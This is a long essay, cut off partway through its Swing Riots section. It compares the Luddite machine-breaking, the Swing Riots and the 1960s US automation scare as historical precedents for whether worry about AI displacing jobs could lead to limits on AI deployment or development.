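# The Luddites, the Swing Riots, the 1960s automation scare and the politics of AI

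## What is being compared, and what counts as resistance?

Workers have responded in very different ways when machines quickly took over their paid work. Some smashed the machines, while others petitioned, went on strike, bargained for a payout, found another job or put up with it. Now that artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write, program and answer customers, economists, historians and journalists are studying these earlier responses to learn whether worry about jobs could grow strong enough to limit how companies use AI, or even how they build it. They most often look at the Luddites, the Swing Riots and the 1960s automation scare.

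### The three episodes

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machinery between 1811 and 1816, first around Nottingham and then in Lancashire and Yorkshire. Knitters, handloom weavers and croppers (skilled men who trimmed the surface of woolen cloth) were losing pay or work as employers turned to power looms, shearing frames and cheaper ways of working the knitting frame. They attacked mostly at night, in small bands, and signed their threats with the name of a legendary machine breaker, Ned Ludd.

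The Swing Riots of 1830–1832 began in Kent and spread across the farming counties of southern and eastern England. Laborers broke threshing machines, which separated grain from its husk. Doing this by hand had kept most farm laborers in work through the winter. They also burned barns and demanded higher wages, and farmers received threatening letters from an imaginary "Captain Swing".

During the American automation scare of the early 1960s, factories were installing automatic machinery and offices were installing computers. In February 1961, *TIME* magazine ran a story on "The Automation Jobless", most of them semiskilled and unskilled factory workers. The scare led unions to negotiate contracts over the new machines and Congress to set up a national commission in 1964 to study the problem, but it did not lead to riots.

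These became the standard comparisons partly through repetition. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, opens with the Luddites and moves straight to the *TIME* story. In the same issue of that economics journal, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015), in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, name the Luddites and Captain Swing as the better-known British protests of the Industrial Revolution. Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, writing for the LSE, say they chose to study the Swing Riots because the modern argument about robot taxes so closely resembles the one people had then. The Luddites are also the main example in *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, a 2026 essay in Transformer, a publication that covers AI.

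There is also a better reason for choosing these three episodes. In each, people at the time blamed machines for lost work, and we now know how it turned out. But the responses ranged from secret sabotage to open riot to a government report, and a comparison can try to explain why they differed.

### Four steps from lost work to limits

Commentators often treat separate events as one, so it helps to split the path from a new machine to a limit on that machine into four steps.

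- Displacement is the loss of a job, of hours or of a skill's market value because a machine does the work.
- Anxiety is worry about displacement, as it shows in polls, petitions or the press, without coordinated action.
- Organized resistance is coordinated action to stop, slow or set terms for a technology. It need not be illegal. A union that negotiates over new equipment counts, and so does a band of men with hammers.
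- A constraint is a law, contract or practical obstacle that limits how people build or use a technology.

Displacement is narrower than technological unemployment, which arises when machines replace labor faster than new work appears. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) show the difference in *Answering the Call of Automation*, a study of how AT&T replaced American telephone operators with mechanical switches between 1920 and 1940. When a city changed over, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Ten years later, women who had held the job were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. But young women who entered the labor market after the change were employed at the same rate as before, many of them as typists, secretaries or food service workers. The switches displaced many operators but caused little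 technological unemployment, so workers may have a grievance even when total employment is healthy.

None of the four steps leads automatically to the next. Displacement, for example, can happen without much anxiety about machines. American factories nearly doubled their output between 1987 and 2018 while their employment fell by about 30%, and better technology accounts for much of that. Yet when the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, asked people in 2016 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology. Workers in easily automated jobs were more likely than others to oppose free trade and immigration, so they may well have been worried about something other than machines.

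People can also be anxious about a technology without acting against it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, described American voters as broadly negative about AI but saw no backlash yet, meaning no concrete demands for punitive policies. The state bills on AI and work that it collected were modest, and mostly dealt with surveillance of workers and automated decisions such as hiring and firing. Campaigns against new data centers, which house the computers that run AI systems, complicate the example because they were already growing. The essay leaned towards attributing them more to dislike of large construction projects nearby than to dislike of AI itself, but this is a guess about motives and hard to check.

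The Luddites got as far as organized resistance, but the law Parliament passed in response protected the machines by making it a capital offense to break them. The government also sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north, according to Transformer.

The steps can also happen out of order. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026, and found politicians arguing over whether to restrain AI in the workplace well before its effects on jobs had become clear. In the three historical episodes, the machines were mostly in place before the politics started. With AI, people can worry about, organize against and even legislate on displacement that has not happened and may not happen.

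### Leaving, protesting, and what people ask for

Displacement sometimes produces little protest, and two terms the economist Albert Hirschman introduced in 1970 are useful for explaining why. People facing decline in a firm, trade or country can leave, which he called exit, or stay and protest, which he called voice. For a farm laborer in 1830, exit meant taking a job in the nearest industrial town, while voice covered everything from signing a petition to burning a barn. Caprettini and Voth found that farmers near fast-growing towns also adopted threshing machines, but those areas saw little violence. The strong link between machines and riots appeared only where the towns were far away.

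A quiet district is weak evidence that nobody lost anything, because the losers may have had somewhere to go. The same caution applies when comparing periods. Mokyr and colleagues note that emigration to North America became an increasingly realistic option after 1840 for people whose livelihoods had disappeared, which was too late for the Luddites and most of the Swing rioters.

Those who choose voice want different things, and the difference matters a good deal for AI. Some want compensation, meaning money, retraining or shorter hours for the people a technology harms. This leaves the technology itself alone. Others want a constraint on the technology. In the 1960s, the American National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress firmly supported compensation. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), recommended an income floor for families and public jobs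 for the long-term unemployed. In an introduction that is not part of the official report, the commission's chairman, Howard Bowen, wrote that there should be "no thought of deliberately slowing down the rate of technological advancement".

Politicians today talk about both compensation and restriction. In the speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied, compensation made up only 2.3% of the responses to AI that speakers mentioned, against 21.8% for regulation and restriction. More than half of the responses concerned investment and faster adoption. The gap between compensation and restriction depends heavily on how compensation is defined, though. Chueri and Törnberg include income support, redistribution and shorter hours, but count training separately, at 20.6%. Counting training as compensation would raise the total to about 23%, roughly level with regulation and restriction. Some of that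 training is meant to speed up adoption, so the true figure for compensation probably lies between 2.3% and 23%.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, gives some reason to doubt that enough compensation would make demands for a constraint go away. In a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, most workers said they would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth said they would stay even if offered up to 120% of it. The question was hypothetical, and people may behave differently when offered real money. Google DeepMind, an AI developer where Jacobs works, also supported the survey. Still, if a fifth is even roughly right, money alone would not satisfy a sizable group of workers, and Jacobs found them in similar proportions among low, middle and high earners.

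Whether politicians respond to any of these demands depends partly on salience, which is how important voters find an issue compared with other issues, whatever their opinion of it. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported polls on both salience and opinion the day before the November 2026 elections. One poll put the economy and living costs far ahead of AI as a concern. In another, 72% of respondents opposed an AI data center in their own community. Gallup's ranking in Saad (2026), *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, was consistent with the first poll, with the economy, healthcare and the Iran war in the lead. Voters can strongly dislike AI and still choose a candidate because of grocery prices. Politicians can therefore safely ignore opposition to data centers, except perhaps in the towns where they are being built.

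Finally, a constraint can limit deployment, which is the use of AI systems in workplaces and products, or development, which is the building of more capable systems. A rule that a human must review automated dismissals limits deployment, while a cap on the computing power a company may use to train a new model limits development. The Luddites and the Swing rioters were fighting over deployment, since they mostly attacked machines that employers were already using. Their example does not show that a public angry about jobs would want to stop research, or would be able to.

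Some proposals would limit both the development and the deployment of AI. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centers, which companies use both to train new models and to run existing ones. Chueri and Törnberg group moratoria with workplace safeguards and robot taxes, so one cannot tell from their figures how many politicians want to slow the building of AI as well as its use.

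### How much can three cases show?

We can learn less from comparing these three episodes than the confident essays on either side suggest. Almost everything changed between Nottingham in 1811 and Detroit in 1961, including food prices, wages, the legal position of unions, the welfare system and the vote. With three cases and at least that many differences, several explanations will fit equally well. But a few cases can refute sweeping claims. For example, one episode of displacement without revolt refutes the idea that displacement always brings revolt.

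Comparisons within a single episode are more reliable. Caprettini and Voth compared English districts that had threshing machines with districts that didn't, under the same Parliament and in the same years. This gave them many observations, rather than the one that a comparison of whole episodes provides. Their findings are about rural England in 1830, and applying them to a modern office still requires an argument.

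A bigger problem is how people choose the cases. The Luddites are famous because they fought, so anyone who lists precedents from memory will leave out the quiet cases and conclude that machines usually provoke resistance. Feigenbaum and Gross describe mechanical switching as one of the largest automation shocks in history, yet the telephone operators it replaced are not among the usual three cases.

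There is also no direct record of what most people thought during the two British episodes, because regular opinion polling began only in the 1930s. Transformer puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands at most, in a country with as many as a million textile workers. We do not know whether the rest approved of the machines, sympathized with the Luddites, or kept quiet for fear of the gallows. Historians have to infer public anxiety from letters, petitions, newspapers and trials, which over-represent people who could write and people who got caught. Scholars also disagree about whether fear of machines was the main cause of the unrest. Mokyr and colleagues think later writers have greatly exaggerated it for both the Luddites and Captain Swing, while Caprettini and Voth find that a riot was twice as likely where farmers had adopted threshers.

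The political systems differ most. Before 1832 most British workers had no vote, and the Reform Act of that year left most of them without one. A knitter who wanted Parliament to restrain an employer could petition its members but could not vote them out. American workers in the 1960s had the vote and legal unions, although many Black Southerners could not vote until 1965. The people now exposed to AI include lawyers, accountants and writers, who, as Transformer points out, have an outsized influence on politics and the media. That should make lawful resistance easier than it was in 1811. But Mokyr and colleagues stress in their summary for the LSE that modern governments can reduce the harm to workers in ways that Regency Britain could not, and people with an income to fall back on have less reason to fight.

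For these reasons *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, treats the Luddite analogy as a heuristic for thinking about organized resistance and warns against reading it as a claim that history repeats itself. That seems about right, because the old cases help identify which conditions to look for but are much less useful for predicting how often those conditions will occur.

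## What did the Luddites want, and why did they organize?

The first Luddites, whose name people now give to anyone who distrusts new technology, worked at machines themselves. They were framework knitters, who made stockings on a hand-powered frame that English workshops had used for about two centuries. The croppers and weavers who followed them had different complaints, so this section begins by covering each region separately.

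### The Midlands: familiar frames, cheap stockings

The knitters lived in and around Nottingham, Leicester and Derby, and most rented their frames from a hosier, the merchant who also gave them work. A good stocking came off the frame in one shaped piece, without a seam. A wide frame could produce large amounts of knitted material, which someone then cut up and sewed into stockings. In *Writings of the Luddites*, a collection of their letters and proclamations, Binfield (2004) identifies these shoddy "cut-ups" as one of the knitters' two main grievances. The other was the hiring of "colts", workers who had not finished the seven-year apprenticeship the law required. Griffin points out in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that wide frames also let hosiers replace men with lower-paid women.

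The knitters wanted fair piece rates, apprenticed workers, no more cut-ups, and wages in money rather than goods. In February 1811 they began by breaking into workshops at Arnold, a village near Nottingham, and removing the jack-wires, without which a frame was useless. According to Griffin, they left the wires in local churches, to be held until the employers met their demands. The employers did not give in. On March 11 a large crowd came to the market place in Nottingham to complain. Magistrates dispersed it, and that night some of the protesters smashed about 60 frames at Arnold.

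The Luddites mostly chose their targets carefully. On January 1, 1812, the knitters issued a declaration from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", which the Marxists Internet Archive reprints as *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*. It listed the frames they intended to break: those making several kinds of "spurious articles", those whose operators earned less than the agreed price, and any whose workers were not paid in "the current coin of the realm". A frame that made good stockings at the full price was supposed to be safe. When Luddites attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811, one of them was shot dead, but the others got in and destroyed the wide frames and the furniture. They left the standard frames alone.

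The magistrate Robert Baker described a similar pattern to the Home Office in a letter of February 1812, which the National Archives include in *Why did the Luddites protest?*. Baker wrote that in many places a fifth of the knitters had been out of work before the trouble started, and that some hosiers had used this to offer work at lower pay. Hosiers who paid more were then undersold in London. The frame breakers mainly targeted firms that underpaid and frames wider than the old ones, and they seldom stole anything. After one raid they returned some stolen cloth the next day. Baker's account is good evidence because he was trying to catch these men and had no reason to flatter them.

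There were exceptions. In January 1812 masked men broke five frames in George Ball's house at Lenton, and the poster offering a £200 reward included a statement from Ball's workmen that every frame had been working at full price. The workmen may have been telling the truth, but they depended on Ball for their living. Baker also knew of attacks for which nobody could find a motive.

### Yorkshire: machines that did the cropper's job

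Woolen cloth needed finishing after it left the loom. Workers first raised the loose fibers on its surface, called the nap, and a cropper then cut the nap level with hand shears that weighed forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill mechanized the raising and the shearing frame mechanized the cutting. Binfield notes that shearing frames could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth, but they required less of the skill and experience that croppers were paid for.

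This left the croppers with less to negotiate about than the Nottingham knitters. A knitter could keep working at a standard frame if the hosier paid properly, but a better piece rate was little use to a cropper whose work had gone to a machine. The Yorkshire Luddites therefore wanted the machines gone. On March 6, 1812, a servant named John Sykes described on oath a raid at Linthwaite, near Huddersfield, a few hours earlier. Thirty or more men with blackened or disguised faces had come in, asked for guns and put the household under guard. They broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine. Their leader threatened to blow up the premises if they returned and found any machinery set up.

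The croppers started with small workshops. Within two weeks of reaching Leeds, Griffin writes, they had destroyed most of the frames that were not in the largest mills or frightened the owners into disabling them. They then turned to the big mills. About 300 men wrecked Joseph Foster's mill at Horbury on April 9, but three nights later soldiers helped William Cartwright hold Rawfolds Mill, and two of the attackers died. After that, the Luddites began attacking people. Cartwright survived an attempt on his life, but George Mellor and other Luddites killed another mill owner, William Horsfall, on his way home from Huddersfield market. Bands also began raiding houses for guns.

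### Lancashire: power looms and hungry crowds

In the cotton towns around Manchester, the new machine was the steam-powered loom, which wove cloth in factories and pushed down what skilled weavers could earn on their handlooms. But these weavers had been fighting over wages for years, and many did not mainly blame machines. In May 1808, after Parliament rejected a bill to guarantee them a minimum wage, the weavers and townspeople of Royton printed a handbill in which they blamed their distress on the war with France, which had obstructed trade, and asked for peace. They also advised weavers elsewhere to go home and avoid anything illegal.

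Power looms stood in large mills, where a few men with hammers could do little, so the attackers came in crowds, often from food riots. On April 13, 1812, spinners from Stockport joined carters and coal miners in a food riot at Macclesfield. The next day the same group forced its way into a steam-powered factory at Edgeley and broke the looms. At Middleton the same month, defenders of Daniel Burton's factory killed five attackers and wounded eighteen, according to Horn (2005) in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*. A crowd of miners then returned to finish the attack.

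Power looms did not threaten the jobs of the miners who joined the Lancashire attacks. Some of these men were probably hungry, some were standing by their neighbors and some may have hated the mill owner, but we can't tell how many had each motive. This makes the Lancashire attacks weaker evidence about attitudes to machinery than the Yorkshire attacks.

In March 1812, someone in Manchester tried to talk the crowds out of opposing machinery with a handbill signed "An Old Weaver". The writer claimed that machinery had multiplied jobs in spinning and weaving fourfold and that cheap cloth was opening markets all over the world, and asked, "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?" The writer also praised machines for letting small children earn their own living, which probably didn't reassure weavers who had to compete with those children for work.

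### Why petitions gave way to hammers

Workers in these trades had first tried lawful methods, asking the courts and Parliament to enforce existing rules that employers were increasingly working around. Legislation dating back to the reign of Edward VI (1547–1553) prohibited the gig mill. Another Tudor statute kept unapprenticed workers out of the woolen trades, and an act of 1563 allowed magistrates to set wages every year.

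Opponents of cloth-finishing machines got no help from the courts. A prosecution over an experimental gig mill in Wiltshire failed in 1795. In 1802, cloth finishers in the county burned mills and farm buildings in a campaign against gig mills and shearing frames. An attempt that year to have a grand jury treat the machines as a legal nuisance also failed. Griffin finds that failure unsurprising, because the fires had terrified the property owners whom the jury represented.

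A society of some 3,000 Gloucestershire weavers had campaigned for stricter limits on unapprenticed labor, but in 1809 Parliament repealed the limits for the whole woolen industry. Griffin calls this a "pivotal moment". One of the petitions that followed supposedly carried more than 130,000 signatures. It failed too, though if that figure is even roughly right, far more people signed it than ever broke a machine. In 1814, while Midlands knitters were still occasionally breaking frames, Parliament also repealed the Elizabethan apprenticeship laws and took away the magistrates' power over wages.

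Unions were not a safe alternative, because the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 had banned them. Macmillan's *Zooming In*, a textbook feature on the Luddites, concludes that direct action was hardly surprising given the ban. The ban surely mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because workers were destroying machines long before it. London weavers burned looms in 1675, and in the late 1770s Nottingham knitters destroyed about 300 frames belonging to one hosier, Samuel Need, after Parliament declined to regulate their pay. The ban also didn't prevent all bargaining. In December 1811 knitters and hosiers negotiated in public, partly through the Nottingham newspapers.

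Hobsbawm gives a more practical reason. Strikes are hard to organize when people work alone or in small groups across many villages, with no strike fund and plenty of unemployed neighbors. In *The machine breakers* (1952), he cites an 1814 letter from Nottingham's town clerk about a strike against the firm of J. and George Ray. Most of that firm's knitters owned their frames, so they could hurt it by stopping work. Other hosiers owned the frames and controlled their workers through them, and the clerk thought breaking those frames was perhaps the knitters' most effective form of pressure. Breaking a frame also kept anyone else from taking the work.

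The war and the harvests explain why the Luddites organized when they did. Britain's Orders in Council, which barred trade with Napoleonic France and countries friendly to it, cut textile makers off from foreign customers. Handloom weavers had won a 20% raise through a two-week strike but lost it when trade slumped in late 1810. Then the harvest of 1811 was bad. Binfield thinks the closed markets and the price of food threatened textile workers at least as much as the machines did. Knitters could not act directly against the Orders, but they could break the hosiers' wide frames, which were in nearby cottages.

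### Letters, oaths and silence

The name Ludd let groups that had never met look like one movement. Griffin traces it to a Ned Lud who destroyed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779, after which people in Leicestershire used the name for any machine breaker. By 1812 a "General Ludd" in Nottingham had, at least on paper, a secretary called Peter Plush and a "General Ludd, junior" in Huddersfield. One Lancashire letter came from "Eliza Ludd". Since anybody could sign with the name, an employer who received a threat could not know whether an armed band or one angry neighbor had sent it.

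Some letters were simple threats, but others imitated official documents. The January declaration begins with "Whereas", like an act of Parliament. It claims that a charter from Charles II authorized the knitters to destroy frames that made goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner", and it declares an act of 1788 against frame breaking "null and void". The writers presented themselves as enforcing the law that Parliament had abandoned. *Record revealed*, from the National Archives, notes that Luddites also wrote to government officials, petitioned and held public protests while the attacks were going on.

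We know about the oaths mainly through informers. *England History. The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, on the Marxists Internet Archive, includes one informer's account to magistrates of a secret committee at Barnsley in Yorkshire in the summer of 1812. New members were "twisted in" by swearing never to name the committee, on pain of death by the first brother who met them. They paid between a penny and a shilling a week to fund delegates' travel. To recognize each other, two members exchanged hand signals, then one asked "What are you?" and the other answered "Determined". The committee reportedly refused to admit Irishmen for fear they would talk.

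Oaths alone probably did not keep people quiet. According to Hobsbawm, nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a single Luddite, although many small employers must have known who had broken their frames. The skilled trades had an advantage because men who had served a long apprenticeship belonged to an established community, shared an idea of the proper price and could clearly see who was undercutting it. Croppers were also hard to replace. Hobsbawm thinks cloth finishers resisted more persistently than others because they kept much of their control over hiring even after machines took over part of the work.

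Apprenticeship does not explain all of it, however. Griffin accepts recent research by the historian Matthew Roberts showing that unions and lawsuits mattered in the town of Nottingham but were not central in the surrounding villages, where many of the attacks took place. Villagers relied on family and neighbors instead. Cotton weavers had no trade identity as established as that of the knitters or croppers, and in Lancashire crowds from several occupations did the most damage. Belonging to a skilled trade made it easier to act in secret and choose targets, but people could riot without it.

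### Soldiers, Parliament and the gallows

Horn estimates that the Midlands Luddites made at least 100 separate attacks in the first year and destroyed about 1,000 of some 25,000 frames, and that the damage across all three regions came to perhaps £100,000. The authorities answered with rewards, spies and troops. Civil officials and leading hosiers in Nottingham set up a secret committee with a £2,000 fund to pay for information, which mostly made relations worse. The government eventually deployed 12,000 soldiers, which Hobsbawm notes was a much larger force than the army Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808.

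In February 1812 ministers also asked Parliament to make frame breaking punishable by death. The maximum penalty until then was fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. Hansard, the official record of debates, covers the third reading in the Commons under *Frame Work Bill*. One member declined to defend the outrages but questioned whether the bill would stop them. When the Lords took it up a week later, the Earl of Liverpool admitted, according to Hansard, that the real difficulty was catching offenders. The bill therefore also obliged people to report frames broken in their houses. Liverpool argued that the fear of death would deter men whom lesser punishments had not, and that Parliament could revise the law later because it was temporary.

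Lord Byron, a young poet with ties to Nottinghamshire, opposed the bill in his first speech in the Lords. He thought that only "absolute want" could have driven honest workers to take such risks, and he blamed most of that want on the war. He conceded that in better times larger machines might have enriched the masters without hurting the men, but said that with goods rotting in warehouses, they made the distress worse. In a speech now famous for its sarcasm, he also made the practical objection that people who would not inform on their neighbors when the penalty was transportation would hardly do so when it was hanging. Lord Holland agreed, and said that the prospect of the law had already made detection harder. The Lord Chancellor replied that improved machinery benefited the workers and that they had misunderstood their own interests.

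The bill became law on March 20, 1812. It is hard to say whether it deterred anyone. Griffin considers it ineffective because attacks went on into March, but it was not yet in force for most of that month. Horn dates the decline of Midlands Luddism to February, before the bill had passed. Parliament replaced the act at the end of 1813.

The act also covered only stocking and lace frames, so it did not apply to the machines that Luddites were breaking in Yorkshire and Lancashire. The best-known executions, at York in January 1813, were carried out under other laws. Mellor was hanged for murdering Horsfall, and other Luddites were hanged after him. History of Information's *Luddite execution poster* shows a sheet printed on January 16 to report one of the hangings. Horn counts more than thirty Luddites hanged in 1812 and 1813, but only two people killed by Luddites and Swing rioters combined.

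The courts were harsher in some places than in others. In 1812 the court at Lancaster acquitted dozens of accused Luddites, and the government offered royal pardons to people who took an oath of loyalty. Binfield says the acquittals and pardons together weakened the movement in the northwest. He attributes the end of Luddism as a whole to spies and soldiers, the repeal of the Orders in Council, somewhat cheaper food, and some concessions on wages and the use of machines. Because these came so close together, nobody can say how much of the result was due to force.

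Occasional attacks continued in the Midlands for several years. The last major one was on June 28, 1816, in Loughborough, where the lace manufacturer John Heathcoat had installed a new type of frame and cut wages by a third during the postwar depression. Sixteen men led by James Towle entered his factory and destroyed more than fifty frames, as Navickas recounts in *Afterword*.

### Bargainers, traditionalists or revolutionaries?

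Historians have argued for decades about what kind of movement this was. In a 1952 essay, Hobsbawm rejected the idea of a blind revolt against progress and called much machine breaking "collective bargaining by riot". On this view, workers wrecked an employer's property to win better terms, and machines were a convenient target. The Midlands fit this view well. The knitters published their terms, and they calmed down for a while when a public meeting in March 1811 resolved to restore the old piece rates. But Hobsbawm went too far in writing that the Midlands attacks "were not... directed against new machinery at all". Baker reported that the frame breakers opposed wide frames as well as low prices, and at Bulwell they distinguished wide frames from others even during a gunfight.

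Bargaining is a poor description of what the croppers were doing when they broke shearing frames. Hobsbawm allowed for such cases by treating hostility to labor-saving machines as a second, less common type of machine breaking. Even then, he argued, workers objected to unemployment and the loss of their customary standard of living rather than to technology as such. That seems right for Yorkshire.

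Adrian Randall and Binfield put more weight on custom and law. They see the Luddites as defending an older arrangement that gave legal backing to apprenticeship, fair prices and honest goods. Macmillan quotes a Luddite song that looked forward to "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price". The BSLS, a British society for the study of literature and science, explains in its review *Binfield, Kevin (ed), Writings of the Luddites* (2017) how Binfield's argument differs by region. Midlands writers appealed to their charter. The Yorkshire croppers had recently lost their legal protections, and soon moved from resisting machines to attacking the political and economic system. Lancashire's weavers had no comparable charter, so they mixed the language of petitions with economic analysis and radical politics.

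This explains better than Hobsbawm's account why workers, or at least the knitters and croppers, felt entitled to break machines. Its weakness is the evidence, because people write letters to persuade, and a knitter who mainly wanted another shilling a week had good reason to cite Charles II. Binfield is careful not to claim that we can learn everything about the movement from the texts.

Historians disagree most sharply over whether Luddism was revolutionary. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), Thompson sought to rescue the Luddite cropper and other losers of the period from "the enormous condescension of posterity". He treated Luddism as a crisis in which the state imposed free-market economics on working people against their will, and saw the oaths and traveling delegates as evidence of a connected and possibly revolutionary movement. Malcolm Thomis argued in *The Luddites*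 (1970) that it was a local affair of isolated villages, with no central leader or committee, and that low wages usually mattered more than machines or politics. Thomis considered the oaths and delegates marginal and distrusted the oral traditions Thompson had relied on.

In the Midlands the evidence favors Thomis. Baker wrote that the authorities had constantly looked for organizers from other districts and never found any evidence of them. The evidence from Lancashire is less clear, because radicals, union men and food rioters were active in the same towns, and it is hard to tell which of the unrest was Luddite.

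Thompson's best case is Yorkshire after the defeat at Rawfolds. The Barnsley informer spoke of 7,000 or 8,000 sworn members in Leeds, 8,000 men around Sheffield nearly ready with arms, and a plan to begin a revolution by attacking the homes of members of Parliament. But the informer had heard the Sheffield figure from a stranger, and the Barnsley members had no weapons. Earl Fitzwilliam, the Crown's chief representative in the West Riding, had looked into similar stories that July. In the *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*, he told the Home Secretary that accounts of men drilling at night were "the offspring of fear". Yet he had no doubt that a secret and dangerous organization existed. It had recently collected every gun in the village of Clifton, which took planning and good information. He thought that its members had first combined to destroy machinery and later turned on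 the owners.

This puts Yorkshire somewhere between the two historians' accounts. There was a real conspiracy, and some of its members probably did talk about overthrowing the government, but nobody has shown that they had an army or a workable plan. Thomis's account makes the 12,000 soldiers hard to explain, since it should not have taken so many to control isolated villagers. Reports like the one from Barnsley, which ministers in London were receiving, may partly explain the number, and the size of the force is better evidence of the ministers' fears than of what the Luddites could have done.

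## Did threshing machines cause the Swing Riots?

In August 1830, fourteen years after the Luddites' last major raid, unrest broke out among farm laborers in Kent, who soon began breaking threshing machines. Most owned no land and worked for tenant farmers by the day or the week. Unlike the knitters and croppers, they had no apprenticeship to defend or agreed prices to enforce. Historians have blamed the riots on the machines, bad harvests, Irish immigration and the Poor Law, the parish-funded system of support for the poor. About 1,400 parishes had at least one riot, so economists can test these explanations by comparing places.

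### From Kent to 45 counties

The first riot took place at Elham, a village in Kent. According to *The Social Dynamics of Collective Action* (Aidt, Leon and Satchell, 2021), the unrest stayed largely within Kent until the end of October. In November it spread quickly through the grain-growing southeast, the Midlands and East Anglia, and it peaked late that month. Rioting then broke out across the rest of England, but it had largely ended by February 1831. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties and calls the riots the largest wave of unrest in English history.

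Attacks on machines were a minority of these incidents. Aidt and colleagues list about 3,070 incidents by type, including 1,306 cases of arson, 538 attacks on threshing machines (fewer than one in five), 289 wage riots, 270 threatening letters and 254 robberies. Caprettini and Voth count 514 threshing machines attacked in the second half of 1830. Letter writers used the name "Captain Swing" much as the Luddites had used Ludd's. One or two people could start a fire or send a letter, while machine breaking drew crowds. Where newspapers gave a number, an attack on a threshing machine involved about 200 people on average, though this is probably too high because the newspaper data leave out gatherings of fewer than ten.

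Local magistrates responded slowly. They depended on volunteers to keep order, many of whom sympathized with the rioters and refused to help. The first machine breakers to stand trial got four days in prison, although the maximum sentence was seven years' transportation. Griffin, whom Aidt and colleagues quote, thinks this leniency encouraged others and writes that protests then spread "literally overnight". A new government took office in November and within a month had arrested 2,000 people, many of whom were later sentenced to death or transportation. The approach of spring also helped to end the riots by bringing more farm work, as did the limited number of barns and machines to attack in a small parish.

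### A winter's work

Laborers threshed by hand with a flail, a wooden tool swung overhead. This hard work supplied up to half of their winter income, according to an estimate that Caprettini and Voth cite. A Canterbury landowner described a parish with 23 barns and no machines, where at least fifteen men could find threshing work until May.

Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but farmers bought more of them after 1810 as prices fell and quality improved. An earlier draft of the study, Caprettini and Voth's *Rage Against the Machines* (2019), estimates the effect on output in its appendices. It uses reports by officials who toured the English counties for the Board of Agriculture. They described 121 machines, 28 of them in enough detail to calculate how much wheat each worker threshed in an hour. A horse-powered machine raised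 output per worker about fivefold, and a water-powered one about tenfold, though the second figure is very rough because it comes from only three machines. The single hand-powered machine saved no labor. Still, even a threefold gain would have removed two-thirds of the threshing work in a village that grew the same amount of grain.

Farmers also used women and boys to run the machines, so the men who had threshed by hand could not count on getting the remaining jobs. Parish returns in the Poor Law report of 1834 suggest that many of these men did not find other winter work. Across 574 parishes, Caprettini and Voth found that unemployment was on average 5.5 percentage points higher in winter than in summer, and that each recorded threshing machine added about two points to this gap. Machines made no difference to unemployment in summer, when nobody threshed. Parishes supplied these figures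 after the riots, when some farmers had already lost their machines, so the effect may have been larger in 1830.

### Finding the machines in old newspapers

Nobody had a list of the parishes that used threshing machines, so Caprettini and Voth made one. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, printed between January 1800 and July 1830, for the phrase "threshing machine". They found 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, most of them for farms that came with a thresher. In July 1829, for example, the *Sherborne Mercury* advertised one at Ashprington in Devon. They added the machines that the Board of Agriculture's officials had located. For the riots, they used a database that the Family and Community Historical Research Society had compiled from court records and newspapers.

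The final sample covers 9,674 parishes in England and Wales, about 5% of which had at least one recorded threshing machine. Riots occurred in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

Parishes with machines might have had more riots for other reasons, such as having more people. Caprettini and Voth therefore used a regression to estimate how riots varied with machines among parishes with similar population density, share of workers in agriculture, ratio of men to women, and distances to Elham and to the nearest town with a newspaper. Each additional machine was associated with 0.39 more riots, or 0.35 when they also allowed for differences between regions. The average parish had 0.308 riots.

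Using the lower figure, we would expect about 29 riots between 1830 and 1832 among 100 average parishes with no recorded machine. If each parish had one machine instead, we would expect about 64.

Only a quarter of those additional riots were attacks on threshing machines, according to separate regressions in the Caprettini and Voth draft. The rest included fires, threats and wage riots. Perhaps losing their winter work made laborers angrier with farmers in general. Or perhaps crowds that had gathered to break machines went on to demand money and higher wages. Either way, counting only broken machines would badly understate the unrest connected with threshing machines.

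### Using clay soil to test for cause

The regression cannot show that machines caused riots, because an unmeasured feature of a parish could have led to both. Farmers who feared riots may also have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer with so many laborers that he had them dig the land with spades instead of plowing it.

To get around this, they used an instrumental variable, something that made farmers more or less likely to have a machine but did not affect riots in any other way. A lottery for free threshing machines would be ideal. The winning parishes would differ from the losing ones only by luck, so if they rioted more, the machines would have to be the reason.

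Threshing machines were not assigned by lottery, but their use depended partly on soil type, which was fixed long before the riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. Britain's heavy clay soils held water and were difficult to work, so farmers grew more of their wheat on lighter land. Farmers on heavy clay therefore had less use for a thresher. Caprettini and Voth used a modern geological map to measure the share of heavy soil in each parish. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with none.

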